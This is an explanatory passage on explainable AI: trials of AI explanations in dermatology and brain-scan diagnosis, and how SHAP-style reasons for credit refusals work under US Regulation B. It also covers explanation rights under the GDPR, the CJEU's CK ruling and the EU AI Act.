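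*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians. Participants saw a model's prediction alone or with a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from a language model. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that every kind of explanation made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the model. The written explanations raised their confidence even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague ones more convincing.

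The physicians resisted wrong advice better than the lay people and did best with the prediction alone. Expertise may not be the only reason for the difference, because lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians listed possible diagnoses for a skin condition.

In a trial by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with the model's predictions alone (p = 0.013). They found no correlation between the size of the gain and a dermatologist's experience. As the title indicates, the explanations imitated a dermatologist's, so the benefit may not carry over to a plain heatmap.

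Some trials of "explainable AI" may not test attributions. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial from *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. A preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), describes the same design and number of participants. Both accounts describe the visual aids as annotations on the scans rather than scores from an attribution method, and an annotation can show a clinician where to look without showing what the model used.

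The annotations made clinicians less likely to reject correct advice, especially in difficult cases with bleeding. Yesil's odds ratio of 1.84 for improved accuracy compares correct annotated advice with no advice, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the annotations. Gaube and colleagues conclude that ignoring correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice. But the advice was correct in 80% of cases, so clinicians had four times as many chances to ignore correct advice as to follow wrong advice.

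### A letter refusing credit

A loan applicant, unlike a clinician in a trial, may see only a letter. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

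The commentary has long described two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. It then lists the factors on which she falls furthest below that average. If the score is a sum of separate terms, these factors are the features with the largest negative SHAP values under marginal absence, and the two methods differ only in the baseline.

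Suppose a lender uses a longer version of the earlier loan formula, with income and debt in thousands and a pass mark of 580:

score = 520 + 2 × income − 30 × missed payments − 4 × debt + 5 × years at address

Our applicant scores 480. The table compares her with each group's averages:

| Feature | Applicant | All applicants | SHAP value | Just passed | SHAP value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
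| Income | 40 | 50 | −20 | 70 | −60 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 1 | −60 | 2 | −30 |
| Debt | 10 | 15 | +20 | 10 | 0 |
| Years at address | 2 | 8 | −30 | 4 | −10 |
| Score | 480 | 570 | −90 | 580 | −100 |

A lender that refuses a woman a loan can accurately give her different reasons for the same decision, depending on which applicants it compares her with. If it gives two reasons, its letter will list missed payments and time at her address when the comparison is with all applicants, but income and missed payments when it is with those who narrowly passed.

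She can't tell from either letter what to do. Missed payments are on both lists, but a perfect payment record would bring her only to 570. Staying at her address would be enough by itself, but only after another 20 years. Debt is on neither list, because she owes no more than the average in either group. But paying it off would add 40 points, and she would reach 580 if two missed payments also dropped off her record. The US rules don't require the lender to tell her this. According to the commentary, the lender doesn't even have to describe how or why a factor counted against her.

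When features interact, the score has no separate points for each factor. The commentary allows other methods that give substantially similar results, but it isn't obvious what "similar" means for such a model. If the lender uses conditional SHAP values, which can give a nonzero value to a feature the model ignores, the letter could name a factor the lender never scored.

### European rights to an explanation

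The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, the contract would have cost €10 a month.

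According to the law firm Arthur Cox, an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA established that such a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with someone.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data (quoted in datenschutz notizen). The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the automated decision, and that a complex formula is not sufficient. The Court suggested that telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

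A ranking of SHAP values doesn't show a refused loan applicant what would change the decision. Suppose the lender's record lists three missed payments, but she missed only one. The ranking gives her a reason to dispute the record, but she can't tell from it that the correction would raise her score only to 540, which is still too low. The lender can find this out by running the model once with the corrected record. The lender could also tell her that she would have passed with an income of 90 thousand.

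People may prefer counterfactual explanations, which show how a changed input would lead to a different result. The review of medical imaging describes a study in which 118 non-experts saw LIME, LRP or counterfactual explanations, and the counterfactual ones did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the researchers relied on questionnaires, and Hase and Bansal's results suggest that good ratings don't prove understanding.

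Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from whoever uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision. These include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. The text adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the right's practical effect also depends on when the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply.

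The person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A list of SHAP values might cover some of the main elements, but not the system's role, such as whether a score of 480 determined the outcome or a loan officer could still have approved the application.
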